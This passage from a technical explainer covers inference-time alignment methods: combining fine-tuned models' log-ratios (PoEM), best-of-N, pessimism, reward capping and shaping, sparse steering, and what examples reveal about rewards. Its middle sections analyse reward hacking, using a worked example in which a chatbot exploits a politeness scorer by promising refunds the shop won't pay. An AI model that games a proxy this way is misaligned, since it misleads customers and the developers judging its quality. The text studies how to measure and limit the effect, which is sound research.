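Suppose the shoe shop has one chatbot trained to be polite, with rewards of 0, 1 and 1 for the three replies, and another trained to offer store credit, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. At $\beta = 1$, the first has log-ratios of −0.52, 0.48 and 0.48, and the second has −0.16, −0.16 and 0.84. Adding the two log-ratios for each reply gives −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32, which are 1 apart, like the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Combining the two models with weights of one therefore gives the same 28%, 38% and 34% as before.

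A new reward rarely comes with known weights, so the program estimates them:

1. It collects several answers to each of a set of prompts and scores them with the new reward.
2. It calculates every existing model's log-ratio for every answer.
3. It subtracts each prompt's average from the scores and log-ratios, because a constant for each prompt doesn't affect the optimum.
4. It finds the weights with which the log-ratios best predict the scores, by least squares.
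5. While generating text, it adds the weighted log-ratios to the reference model's log-probabilities, token by token.

For rewards based on simple text features, about 100 prompts with four answers each gave nearly the same weights as the full set of 323 prompts.

Most of the experiments trained a small set of added weights in Qwen3-0.6B. Twenty versions learned different text features through GRPO, and another twenty learned the same features through DPO. Further groups used PPO with conventional reward models. For each new reward, Hamidieh and colleagues also trained on that reward directly, which is the result PoEM is meant to predict, and measured what share of the resulting reward gain the combined model recovered.

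When the new reward was a weighted sum of old ones, PoEM recovered 0.78 to 1.08 of the gain with the models trained on conventional reward models. A value above 1 means it earned more reward than the trained model. With the text-feature models, the combined change was initially too small because weakly related log-ratios partly cancel when averaged. After a correction calculated from the sizes of the log-ratios, PoEM recovered 0.83 to 1.00 of the gain.

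PoEM also predicted trade-offs. In one test, training rewarded both correctness and brevity in answers to maths problems. PoEM's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's and its average length within 15 tokens, while the best single existing model could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens. For text features learned through GRPO, however, the existing model with the largest weight came about as close to the trained model's reward as the combination did.

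### Rewards outside the existing set

A genuinely new reward is a harder test. Before generating any text, the program can measure coverage, the share of the variation in the new reward's scores that the log-ratios explain on prompts left out of the fit. If $r$ is the score of an answer minus its prompt's average and $\hat r$ is the prediction,

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{\sum (r - \hat r)^2}{\sum r^2}.$$

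A value of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than predicting each prompt's average. Hamidieh and colleagues left out one trained model at a time and predicted it from the others. They counted a reward as covered if its coverage exceeded 0.3. For ten models trained on varied reward models, they used a modified measure and split the group at the median, because every value was below 0.3. The table gives median recovery, and its last column counts predictions that were closer to the trained model than the reference model was.

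| Training of the existing models | Covered | Share of gain recovered | Closer than the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, text features | Yes | 0.55 | 9 of 9 |
| GRPO, text features | No | 0.22 | 5 of 11 |
| DPO, text features | Yes | 0.69 | 3 of 9 |
| DPO, text features | No | 0.29 | 0 of 11 |
| PPO, reward models | Upper half | 0.60 | 4 of 5 |
| PPO, reward models | Lower half | 0.43 | 3 of 5 |

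Only 3 of the 23 covered predictions failed, compared with 15 of the 27 others. The definition of failure is lenient, since a prediction failed only if it recovered less than half the gain and was no closer to the trained model than the reference model was. The threshold of 0.3 came from an earlier test on the same models, so it may work less well on other models. The text-feature tests used only 30 evaluation prompts and answers of at most 96 tokens.

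In a more practical test, PoEM used models trained on five smaller reward models to predict the result of training on an eight-billion-parameter one. It recovered all the gain, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the trained model than a second training run was. But the smaller reward models came from the same family as the large one and had learned from the same preferences. With nine reward models from other groups, PoEM recovered 0.60 of the gain, less than the 0.70 from best-of-16.

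The DPO rows show the weaker match for models trained offline, on a fixed set of answers rather than on their own output. PoEM recovered as much of the reward as it did with GRPO, but the reference model was often closer to the trained model than PoEM's distribution was. Even for weighted sums of old rewards, PoEM was closer in only 13 of 32 cases, compared with 32 of 32 for GRPO. Offline training doesn't correct the probabilities of answers outside the fixed set, so their log-ratios may be partly accidental. This would fit the sensitivity to wording that Razin and colleagues found in DPO's log-ratio, though neither study tested the connection.

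Log-ratios may also contain less information about a reward than the identity suggests. Across the twenty GRPO models, the log-ratios varied in about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. With the ten varied reward models, nine of the log-ratios explained a median of 88% of the variation in the tenth, while nine of the rewards explained only 50% of the variation in the tenth reward. Different rewards seem to push a model in similar directions, perhaps because the reference model makes some changes much easier than others. This makes training more predictable, but it also means we can't expect to recover the full reward from a trained model's log-ratio.

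### Why a poor judge can still be a good predictor

Another group consisted of four models trained on highly rated reward models. Coverage was below 0.12 for every left-out reward, so the log-ratios explained little of the variation in that reward's scores between answers. PoEM still recovered 56% to 83% of the gain. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that these reward models largely agree with one another.

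A simple calculation shows how weak judgement and good prediction can go together. If rewards and log-ratios are jointly normal under the reference model, with correlation $\rho$, then tilting the model by the log-ratio gives $\rho$ times the best possible gain at the same KL divergence. That best gain is the $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$ from the discussion of Bayesian updating. With $\rho = 0.3$, the log-ratio explains only 9% of the variance in reward and is often wrong about individual answers, but tilting by it still gives 30% of the best possible gain. If ordinary reward training also falls well short of the best tilt, as it did in the experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, then a log-ratio can recover most of the gain from training without being accurate on individual answers.

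### What a better benchmark score can hide

The same caution applies to contrastive decoding, because a higher benchmark score may come partly from the plausibility cut-off rather than from information in the contrast. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.92 to "yes" and 0.08 to "no". A cut-off at a tenth of the highest probability removes "no". If "yes" is correct, accuracy rises from 92% under random sampling to 100%, even with the contrast strength set to zero.

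A contrast can also correct a model's general tendency towards one answer. Suppose a vision-language model answers 100 questions about whether an object is present in an image. It answers "yes" to 35 of the 50 questions where the object is present and 5 of the 50 where it is absent, so its accuracy is 80%. A decoder that makes "yes" likelier on every question might add ten correct "yes" answers and four wrong ones, which would raise accuracy to 86% without using any new information about the images. The same decoder would probably reduce the accuracy of a model that already answers "yes" too often.

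Researchers can check for both effects by comparing contrastive decoding with greedy decoding, the cut-off alone, and a fixed bonus for "yes". Alignment-aware decoding passes part of this test. It beat greedy decoding from the same DPO model, but lost that advantage when it used a generic reference model, even though the cut-off stayed in place.

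## What happens as the reweighting is made stronger

Each method described so far has a number that sets its strength, such as $\gamma$ for a contrast, $1/\beta$ for a reward, or $N$ for best-of-$N$. Raising it helps only while the amplified score agrees with real quality. Past some point, quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. This can happen even without a stated reward, because the method still amplifies a score.

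### A score that is right most of the time

Suppose 90.9% of a shop chatbot's answers are ordinary, 9% are good and 0.1% are exploiting, such as one that pleases the customer by promising a refund the shop won't pay. A politeness scorer gives these three types proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Their true rewards, or their value to the shop, are 0, 1 and −5. The table shows the effect of tilting the reference model by the proxy with weight $w$.

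| Weight of the proxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 90.9% | 78.3% | 55.8% | 29.1% | 2.5% |
| Good answers | 9.0% | 21.1% | 40.8% | 57.9% | 36.8% |
| Exploiting answers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 12.9% | 60.7% |
| Expected proxy reward | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.58 |
| Expected true reward | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.07 | −2.67 |

The true reward peaks near $w = 1.9$. Differentiating the tilt shows why:

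$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_w[\text{true}] = \text{Cov}_w(\text{true}, \text{proxy}).$$

Increasing the strength helps as long as the two rewards are positively correlated among the answers the program currently gives. Most of the variation is at first between ordinary and good answers, which the proxy ranks correctly, but it shifts to being between good and exploiting answers, which the proxy ranks wrongly. The correlation falls from 0.75 at $w = 0$ to −0.54 at $w = 3$. A scorer that does well in tests on ordinary output can therefore still fail once a program optimises against it.

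The calculation is the same wherever the scores come from. If the three answers had log-ratios of 0, 1 and 2 between a warm prompt and a curt one, tilting whole answers with $\gamma$ in place of $w$ would give the same table. Steering without a written reward can therefore have the same effects.

The true reward also depends on how a method uses the score. On these answers, best-of-29 and the tilt at $w = 3.5$ both have a KL divergence of about 2.03, but the expected true reward is 0.77 for best-of-29 and −0.50 for the tilt. Best-of-$N$ uses only the ranking of the scores and can make an answer at most $N$ times more likely, whereas this tilt makes the exploiting answer 220 times more likely. Best-of-$N$ also fails with enough samples, and its expected true reward is −2.79 at $N = 1{,}000$.

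### The limits of best-of-N

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out how good the result can be when the reward model is imperfect. They measure the reward model's error by $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared difference between proxy and true reward on the reference model's answers. In the example, the exploiting answer's score is wrong by 7, but $\varepsilon^2$ is only 0.049 because the reference model rarely gives that answer.

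The second quantity is coverage, which measures how readily the reference model produces the answers we want. For an ideal distribution $\pi^*$,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

If the ideal is always to give the good answer, $C$ is $1/0.09$, or about 11. A high $C$ means poor coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that every method, however much computation it uses, has cases where its expected true reward falls short of the ideal by at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. Making good answers ten times rarer makes this bound about three times larger.

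For best-of-$N$ they prove that, up to a constant factor and once $N$ is large enough, the shortfall is at most

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The first term shrinks with $N$ because more samples make it likelier that one is good. The second grows because more samples also make it likelier that one has a badly inflated score. Even the best $N$ can leave a shortfall of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001 when $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Best-of-$N$ does match the best possible rate if the largest value of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is small, and not just the average.

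Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which charges more for very large increases in an answer's probability. Its target is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0, \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's weight now grows in proportion to its score above $\lambda$ instead of exponentially. At $\beta = 0.1$ the chatbot gives good answers 90.7% of the time and exploiting ones 2.0%, for a true reward of 0.81.

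To sample from this target, the program draws $N$ answers and uses their scores to estimate $\lambda$. It then goes through a set of draws, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. For a fixed $\beta$, drawing more answers only brings the output closer to the target, so extra computation cannot push the result below a guaranteed level. The developer still has to choose $\beta$ well, because at $\beta = 0.01$ the true reward in the example drops to 0.34.

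The experiments used a small model, Phi-3-Mini, with $N = 8{,}192$ and four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unguided model. The MMLU results cover only the mathematics and chemistry questions.

| | OASST, 1.4 billion | Gemma, 2 billion | Llama, 3 billion | ArmoRM, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-$N$ | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
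| MMLU, best-of-$N$ | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-$N$ | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-$N$ did worse on school maths than no guidance. With the Llama reward model, best-of-$N$ and pessimism performed about equally well, even with thousands of samples. The comparison favours pessimism, because it used the best $\beta$ but fixed $N$ at a deliberately large value, and Huang and colleagues note that many of the differences aren't statistically significant. They suspect that marking answers only as right or wrong hides pessimism's advantage, since the two kinds of coverage are then equal for the ideal distribution.

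### Choosing the strength

If true reward rises to a single peak and then falls, the best strength is simple to search for. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that, for a family of methods including best-of-$N$ and the exponential tilt, expected true reward changes direction at most once as strength increases. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

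The theorem is too strong as stated, because it claims to hold for any bounded true reward. Suppose one answer in a million has a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 1, and the exploiting answers make up the rest of the 0.1%. Best-of-$N$ then improves until $N$ is about 29, gets worse as it selects exploiting answers more often, and improves again once $N$ reaches the millions. For best-of-$N$ and the tilt, the conclusion holds when true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Many scorers plausibly meet this condition, but a developer has to check it.

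Khalaf and colleagues propose a tuning procedure, HedgeTune, that searches for the peak using a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. It therefore needs some trustworthy ratings, though far fewer than training a reward model would. Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one parameter to tune, $\mu$. It sets the number of samples to one plus a Poisson variable with mean $\mu$ and returns the highest-scoring sample. If proxy scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, its KL divergence exceeds that of the best tilt with the same expected proxy reward by at most 0.007. An operator can then adjust $\mu$ to move along nearly the whole range of optimal tilts without retraining.

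A cruder approach is to try several strengths and stop before quality drops. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ARGS this way on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. GPT-4 compared 300 guided answers at each strength with unguided ones. The paper reports no reward hacking at 0.5. Higher strengths raised the average reward, and the highest would have looked best by that measure alone, but the share of guided answers that GPT-4 judged better or equal dropped below 40%.

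A developer who can score the failure separately from the reward can control it more systematically. Chittepu and colleagues replace the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ scores harm, and choose $\lambda$ so that average harm meets a fixed limit. Under the exact tilt, average harm never increases as $\lambda$ rises, so a binary search on a small set of prompts finds the right value.

In the example, exploiting answers have a cost of 1, all others have a cost of 0, and the budget is 1%. Meeting this budget at $w = 3$ requires $\lambda \approx 0.90$, and the true reward improves from −0.07 to 0.61. The guarantee covers only average cost under the exact tilt, and it depends on the cost model detecting the exploiting answers. The developer still has to set the overall strength of the tilt.

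### Whether reward-free methods follow the same curve

Contrasting a model with and without some context has a safer range of strengths than applying a reward does. As $\gamma$ increases from 0 to 1, the output distribution moves from the one the model learned without the context to the one it learned with it. Above 1, it goes beyond both, which can exaggerate the context's effect and lower the quality of the text.

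The rise-then-fall curve appears for contrasts. Results were best at $\gamma = 0.5$ in the style-imitation test of He and colleagues, and in other tests stronger contrasts exaggerated traits or lowered accuracy on some tasks. But most of these experiments tested only a few strengths, or measured how well the output matched the context without measuring its quality, so we can't tell from them where the peak usually lies.

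Steering vectors can also fail through over-steering, in which the score itself falls because the output has degenerated. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking. The very large vectors that Bigelow and colleagues used, which pushed answers back towards 50%, look more like over-steering than reward hacking.

A fixed vector can also do harm on tasks with many steps. *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents in four simulated environments, including household chores and online shopping. It compared no steering, a single vector from contrastive activation addition, and the paper's own method, which builds a new vector for each task from similar past attempts.

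| Average score | No steering | Fixed vector | Vector built for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3, 4 billion | 22.60 | 18.58 | 28.87 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 28.14 | 16.84 | 31.39 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 30.63 | 22.79 | 36.32 |

The fixed vector did the most damage in the shopping environment, where the eight-billion-parameter model's score fell from 46.25 to 20.66. On household chores, the same model improved from 39.55 to 47.01. Steering without a reward can therefore badly reduce performance, but each result comes from a single steering strength, so we can't tell how performance changes as steering gets stronger. The success of the task-specific vectors suggests that the fixed vector's direction was at least part of the problem, so applying it more weakly might have reduced the harm without improving performance.

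### Cut-offs and caps

The plausibility cut-off of contrastive decoding removes rare options before the contrast can amplify them. If we treat each answer in the example as a single token, a cut-off at 5% of the highest probability removes the exploiting answer and keeps the good one. Expected true reward then approaches 1 as the weight grows. Alignment-aware decoding used a cut-off at 10%, which is a probability of 0.0909 in this example. That removes the good answer as well and leaves only ordinary ones. The cut-off removes answers because they are rare, and good answers may be nearly as rare as bad ones.

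Cut-offs also act on one token at a time, so they prevent sudden nonsense better than gradual drift. With a 10% cut-off, each chosen token is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one at that step, but a hundred such choices can still produce an answer $10^{100}$ times less likely than if every token had been as likely as the top choice.

Capping the reward also limits how far the reweighting can move the model. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, the tilt cannot multiply any answer's probability by more than $e^{B/\beta}$, so the KL divergence is at most $B/\beta$. In the example, a cap of 1 gives the good and exploiting answers the same score, which raises the true reward at $w = 5$ from −2.67 to 0.88. The cap helps here because the proxy's mistake lies entirely above it, but it would lower the true reward if the highest-scoring answers really were the best.

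In the ARGS experiment, capping each token's reward at 2 prevented reward hacking even at higher strengths, and a cap of 5 reduced it. Both caps lowered the reward model's score. Because these caps apply per token, so does the limit of $B/\beta$, and the total divergence can grow with the length of the answer.

### Correcting for the reference model's pull

A weak tilt has the opposite problem, leaving the output close to the reference model's. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. If a user values these replies at 1 and 2, respectively, using those values as rewards at $\beta = 1$ gives the neutral reply only 23% of the time, for an average user value of 1.23. Using rewards of 0 and 3 raises the neutral reply's share to 69% and the average user value to 1.69.

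With two replies, this is the same as tripling the strength. With more, the developer has a real choice about which replies to promote. Wang and colleagues treat this choice as a Stackelberg game, in which the developer commits first to a reward between 0 and $B$ for each reply, and the model responds with the corresponding tilt. They prove that the best choice gives the full $B$ to every reply whose value to the user is above a threshold and 0 to every reply below it. The threshold equals the average value that the user ends up getting, and a program can estimate it for each prompt from a few samples.

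This rule gives the chatbot a true reward of 0.62 at $B/\beta = 3$, 0.88 at 5 and −2.57 at 7 when the proxy stands in for the user's values. At 7, the average proxy reward exceeds 1, so the threshold rises above the good answers' proxy rewards and only answers that exploit the proxy get the bonus. The shaping corrects for the reference model's influence but not for errors in the proxy, so $B/\beta$ still needs a tight limit.

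In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, partly because the sharp version performed badly when $B$ was large. They tested the smooth version with eight-billion-parameter models on questions from two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP. The table gives average scores from the reward model that guided the decoding.

| | Unguided | Usual reward | Shaped reward |
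|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Llama 3, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama 3, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |
| Qwen3, HH-RLHF, Controlled Decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3, SHP, Controlled Decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. GPT-4 judged the shaped version better than the usual one, or tied with it, in about 67% of comparisons. Simple capping did less well, reaching 3.29 with ARGS and 2.96 with Controlled Decoding on the Qwen3 SHP test. The Llama results leave out Controlled Decoding because it gave no meaningful improvement even with the usual reward.

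### Steering only some of the tokens

Strong guidance also causes mistakes at positions where the model already gives the correct token a high probability. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.99 and a wrong one 0.001, and the scorer overrates the wrong one by 1. The wrong token's probability is 0.3% at strength 1 but 13% at strength 5. Ten such positions at strength 5 give a 75% chance of at least one mistake.

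Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, avoid this by applying the score, which comes from a trained value model, only where the next-token distribution has high entropy. The unmodified model chooses all other tokens. An entropy threshold of about 1, equivalent to a choice among roughly three equally likely tokens, worked best across models.

In nearly all the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models tested, steering between 20% and 80% of tokens worked best. Steering more gave no further gain and sometimes reduced quality. Steering at random positions did worse, so the benefit depends on which tokens are steered as well as how many. Harmful prompts produced more high-entropy positions than ordinary prompts, so the same entropy threshold led to more steering on safety tests.

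Raising the strength while steering every token made two Qwen3 models clearly worse at following instructions. Sparse steering at higher strengths gave better results than steering every token. Steering about 20% of tokens also roughly matched best-of-8 with a quarter of the computation in most settings.

A poor scorer causes problems however many tokens are steered. Steering every token of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with ARGS raised the harmlessness score from −6.47 to −3.51 but lowered the helpfulness score from 1.81 to −9.57. Steering every token with the trained value model instead gave scores of 16.25 for harmlessness and 5.53 for helpfulness. The judge was a reward model from the same series as the one that supplied the training scores, so the two may share some errors, though a check with GPT-4o found similar trends. Entropy is also an imperfect guide to which tokens matter,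 because a model can be confident about a token that leads the whole answer astray.

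## What a few examples can determine about a reward

A shop without a good scorer may still have ten replies that its manager liked, and a developer could try to infer a reward from them. This is an example of inverse reinforcement learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the general problem to 1964, when the control theorist Kalman asked whether one could infer a controller's cost function from its actions.

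Even unlimited examples don't fully determine the reward. Some of the remaining ambiguity has no effect on a program's answers, but some affects how the program behaves on new prompts.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the rewards for which a given way of acting is optimal. These always include useless ones. For example, if every reply earns the same reward, whatever the shop's staff write is optimal.

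How much we can learn depends on how the demonstrator chooses. If a clerk always offers store credit, we learn only that store credit has the highest reward. The other replies could be slightly worse or much worse. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this limitation applies to all demonstrators who always take the best action. We learn more from a clerk who varies the replies according to an exponential tilt, because the log-ratios then give the gaps between rewards.

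Cao and colleagues worked out what remains open in this more favourable case. They assume that we know the demonstrator's exact probabilities and the strength of the regularisation. Even so, we can assign any value $V(s)$ we like to each unfinished text, and exactly one reward will fit both those values and the behaviour. Adapted to text and a reference model, it is the earlier formula for a token's log-ratio, solved for the reward:

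$$r(s,v) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)} + V(s) - V(s\,v),$$

with $V$ set to zero for finished answers.

Counting gives the same result. The two-token language used earlier has three unfinished texts (the empty one, $a$ and $b$), each with two possible next tokens, so it has six token rewards. The two probabilities after each text add up to one, so the model's probabilities give only three independent numbers. That leaves three numbers free, the values of $V$ for the three unfinished texts. Changing $V$ of the empty text raises or lowers the total reward of all four answers equally, while changing $V(a)$ or $V(b)$ only moves reward between the first token and the second.

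Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrators' behaviour in two environments determines their reward up to one constant, if the reward is the same in both environments and actions have sufficiently different consequences. This doesn't help when a model only writes text, because adding a token has the same consequence in every environment, which is that the text becomes one token longer.

### Potential-based shaping

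The free values first attracted attention as a way to speed up learning. Developers often add small bonuses for progress, and these can backfire. A chatbot that earns a bonus for every apology, for instance, does best by apologising forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses of the wrong form. A safe bonus is the change in some potential $\Phi$, which can be any function of the text so far:

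$$r'(s,v) = r(s,v) + \Phi(s\,v) - \Phi(s).$$

When we add up the rewards along an answer, the intermediate potentials cancel, as the intermediate values did in the pretrained reward. If finished answers have potential zero, only $-\Phi(x)$ remains, which is constant for a given prompt $x$, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, any change other than adding potential differences, multiplying the reward by a positive number, or adding a constant can make a worse policy optimal.

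Rafailov and colleagues showed that shaping also doesn't change people's predicted choices between answers to the same prompt. However many of these choices we collect, we therefore can't use them to determine which token earned the reward.

This is harmless for complete replies, but not for a decoder that adds each token's reward to its log-probability. The table gives three sets of token rewards for the shoe example at $\beta = 1$. In all three, the rewards on later tokens offset the earlier differences, so the complete replies still have total rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

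| Reward for opening with "No" | Reward for opening with "Sorry" | How often the decoder opens with "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 0 | 1.36 | 28% |
| 2 | 0 | 92% |

The exact tilt opens with "No" 28% of the time. The middle row matches this because its potential is the soft value. With a reward of 2 for "No", a later token's reward cancels the 2, but by then the decoder has already committed to a curt refusal. A developer who infers token rewards from examples should therefore use them to score whole answers or fit a value function.

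### Which gaps matter

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a general test. Take all the rewards that fit the data equally well and ask whether they lead to the same result in the intended use. If they do, we don't need to know which of them is correct. For decoding, the test gives these results:

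| What the examples leave open | Harmless for | Matters for |
|---|---|---|
| A constant for each prompt | Choosing among answers to one prompt | Comparing scores between prompts, for example to decide which customers need a human |
| Shaping terms | Scoring finished answers | Adding token rewards directly to logits |
| The scale of the reward | Best-of-$N$, or a tilt whose strength the developer tunes afterwards | Adding a second reward or a fixed cap |
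| The gaps between rewards, when we know only their order | Best-of-$N$ | Tilting |
| Rewards for prompts unlike the examples | Prompts like the examples | New kinds of prompt |

We can't infer the scale of the reward separately from $\beta$ by observing behaviour, so the clerk's replies fit rewards of 0, 1 and 2 just as well as rewards of 0, 10 and 20. If the developer then subtracts a penalty of 5 for promising too much, the penalty exceeds the full range of the small rewards but is only a quarter of the range of the large ones. Tuning the overall strength can't correct this because it scales the reward and the penalty together, so the developer needs some examples in which the two goals conflict.

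New kinds of prompt are the most serious problem. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in addition to the ambiguity from shaping, the reward can take any value in situations that the behaviour never reaches. Replies about shoes never pass through a text about a late delivery, so they do not constrain the reward there. Skalse and colleagues note that when the new situations barely overlap with the old ones, the learned reward depends mostly on the assumptions built into the learning algorithm.

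They also prove that a small change in the odds of an action's outcomes can make the learned reward arbitrarily wrong, because the data may determine only the action's average reward over those outcomes. This could affect an agent whose search engine changes, but not a model that only writes, since each token has a single outcome.

We can therefore use ten replies about shoes to infer the reward for replies about deliveries only if we assume that the reward has something in common across the two topics, such as the weight it gives to warmth. That assumption may well be reasonable, but we can't confirm it from those ten replies.

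### Demonstrations, comparisons and accept/reject labels

A demonstration shows one good answer but not which alternatives are bad. A few demonstrations also can't determine the demonstrator's probabilities, which the theory above assumes are known. A method that extracts a reward from a few demonstrations therefore needs a rule for choosing among the many rewards that fit them.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) use such a rule in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned models with 250 million to three billion parameters, adding a multiple of the squared implied reward of each demonstrated token to the usual next-token loss. Adding the same number to every logit at a position leaves the usual loss unchanged but changes the extra term, which pushes rewards towards zero. The models performed as well as ordinarily trained ones or better, and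 their outputs were more varied. But the preference for small rewards comes from the loss and isn't evidence of what the demonstrators wanted.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, instead assume a finite list of candidate rewards, each classifying every answer as correct or incorrect. They don't assume that the demonstrator follows a simple rule when choosing among correct answers. Training a model to make the demonstrations as likely as possible can fail in this setting, but the number of demonstrations their own method needs grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. Ignoring constants, 1,024 candidates and a target error of 5% would require about 140 demonstrations.

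A pairwise comparison shows a worse answer next to a better one. Inconsistent judges can be more informative than perfect ones. If people choose store credit over a polite refusal 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of 1 between the rewards, and 88% gives a gap of 2. If they always choose store credit, the gap could be any positive number. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, comparisons with this kind of noise determine more about the reward than error-free ones. This depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form. It also takes dozens of judgements of the same pair to tell 73% from 88%, so a few comparisons reveal little more than how the answers rank.

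How much preference data can determine about a reward also depends on what people compare. The data usually pair two finished answers to the same prompt, which leaves one unknown constant in the reward for every prompt. In the theory of Skalse and colleagues, noisy comparisons between answers to different prompts would leave only one unknown constant overall, and comparisons between arbitrary fragments would determine every token's reward. But people may not be able to judge such pairs sensibly, since it is hard to say, for example, whether a good poem is better than a correct tax return.

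Accept/reject labels are an easier way to determine the overall level. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats the reward of each answer as a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. Comparisons alone can't show whether all the means have shifted by the same amount, or whether all the means and spreads have been rescaled together. Asking two absolute questions about each answer removes both ambiguities. Suppose "acceptable" means a reward above 0 and "excellent" a reward above 1. If 84% of judgements call a reply acceptable and 50% call it excellent, its mean and spread must both be 1. This assumes people use the same two thresholds for every prompt.

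### How many examples it takes to choose a reward

Suppose a language model already distinguishes ten qualities of a reply, such as warmth and brevity, and the manager either likes or dislikes each one. There are then $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible rewards. An error-free comparison has two possible results, so it isn't guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining candidates. Ten comparisons can be enough if each pair of replies differs in only one quality, and no method can guarantee finding the right reward with fewer.

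Mistakes raise the number considerably. In information theory, a yes-or-no answer that is right with probability $q$ provides at most

$$1 + q \log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. For $q = 0.8$ this is 0.28, so finding the ten bits that identify one of 1,024 rewards takes at least about 36 comparisons. Simple methods need more. If the developer asks about each quality five times and goes with the majority, that makes 50 comparisons, and the chance of getting all ten qualities right is still only 55%.

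Badly chosen pairs also waste effort. If candidate rewards holding 90% of the remaining probability predict the same result, even an error-free comparison provides only 0.47 bits on average. Accept/reject labels have the same limit when people reject nine answers out of ten. Picking the best of 32 drafts can provide up to five bits, so in principle two picks could identify the reward. A demonstration written from scratch contains far more information, but much of it is about wording unrelated to the reward.

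Prior knowledge reduces how much information the examples must provide. If one in eight possible rewards favors warmth and the manager wants warmth, three bits are enough to single out the warm rewards. Estimating $\lambda$ from a single text, as Context Steering does, is even easier because the context is given and only one number is unknown.

Learning a new quality is much harder. *Learning from Failures* (2025) studies rewards that are weighted sums of the numbers in a model's representation of an answer, and notes that many sets of weights explain the same preferences. Llama 3.1 8B keeps 4,096 numbers per position, so ten comparisons leave at least 4,086 independent directions in which we can change the weights without affecting any of the ten predictions. Such a change could still reverse the prediction for an eleventh comparison. With a few examples, a program can therefore select among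 rewards that the model already represents, but it can't build a new one.

### The alignment dimension

The number of candidate rewards is a crude measure of how hard learning is, since some infinite sets of rewards are easy to learn. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives a measure that separates learnable sets from unlearnable ones. In the paper's setting, each reward either accepts or rejects an answer. The program receives prompts with several answers from the reference model, each marked accepted or rejected. It then has to choose an accepted answer to a new prompt from a fresh set of drafts.

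Their measure, the alignment dimension, counts how many choices the set of rewards leaves independent. Suppose the shop has a formal and a casual reply to a refund question, and likewise to a delivery question. Consider four rewards that each accept one reply per question:

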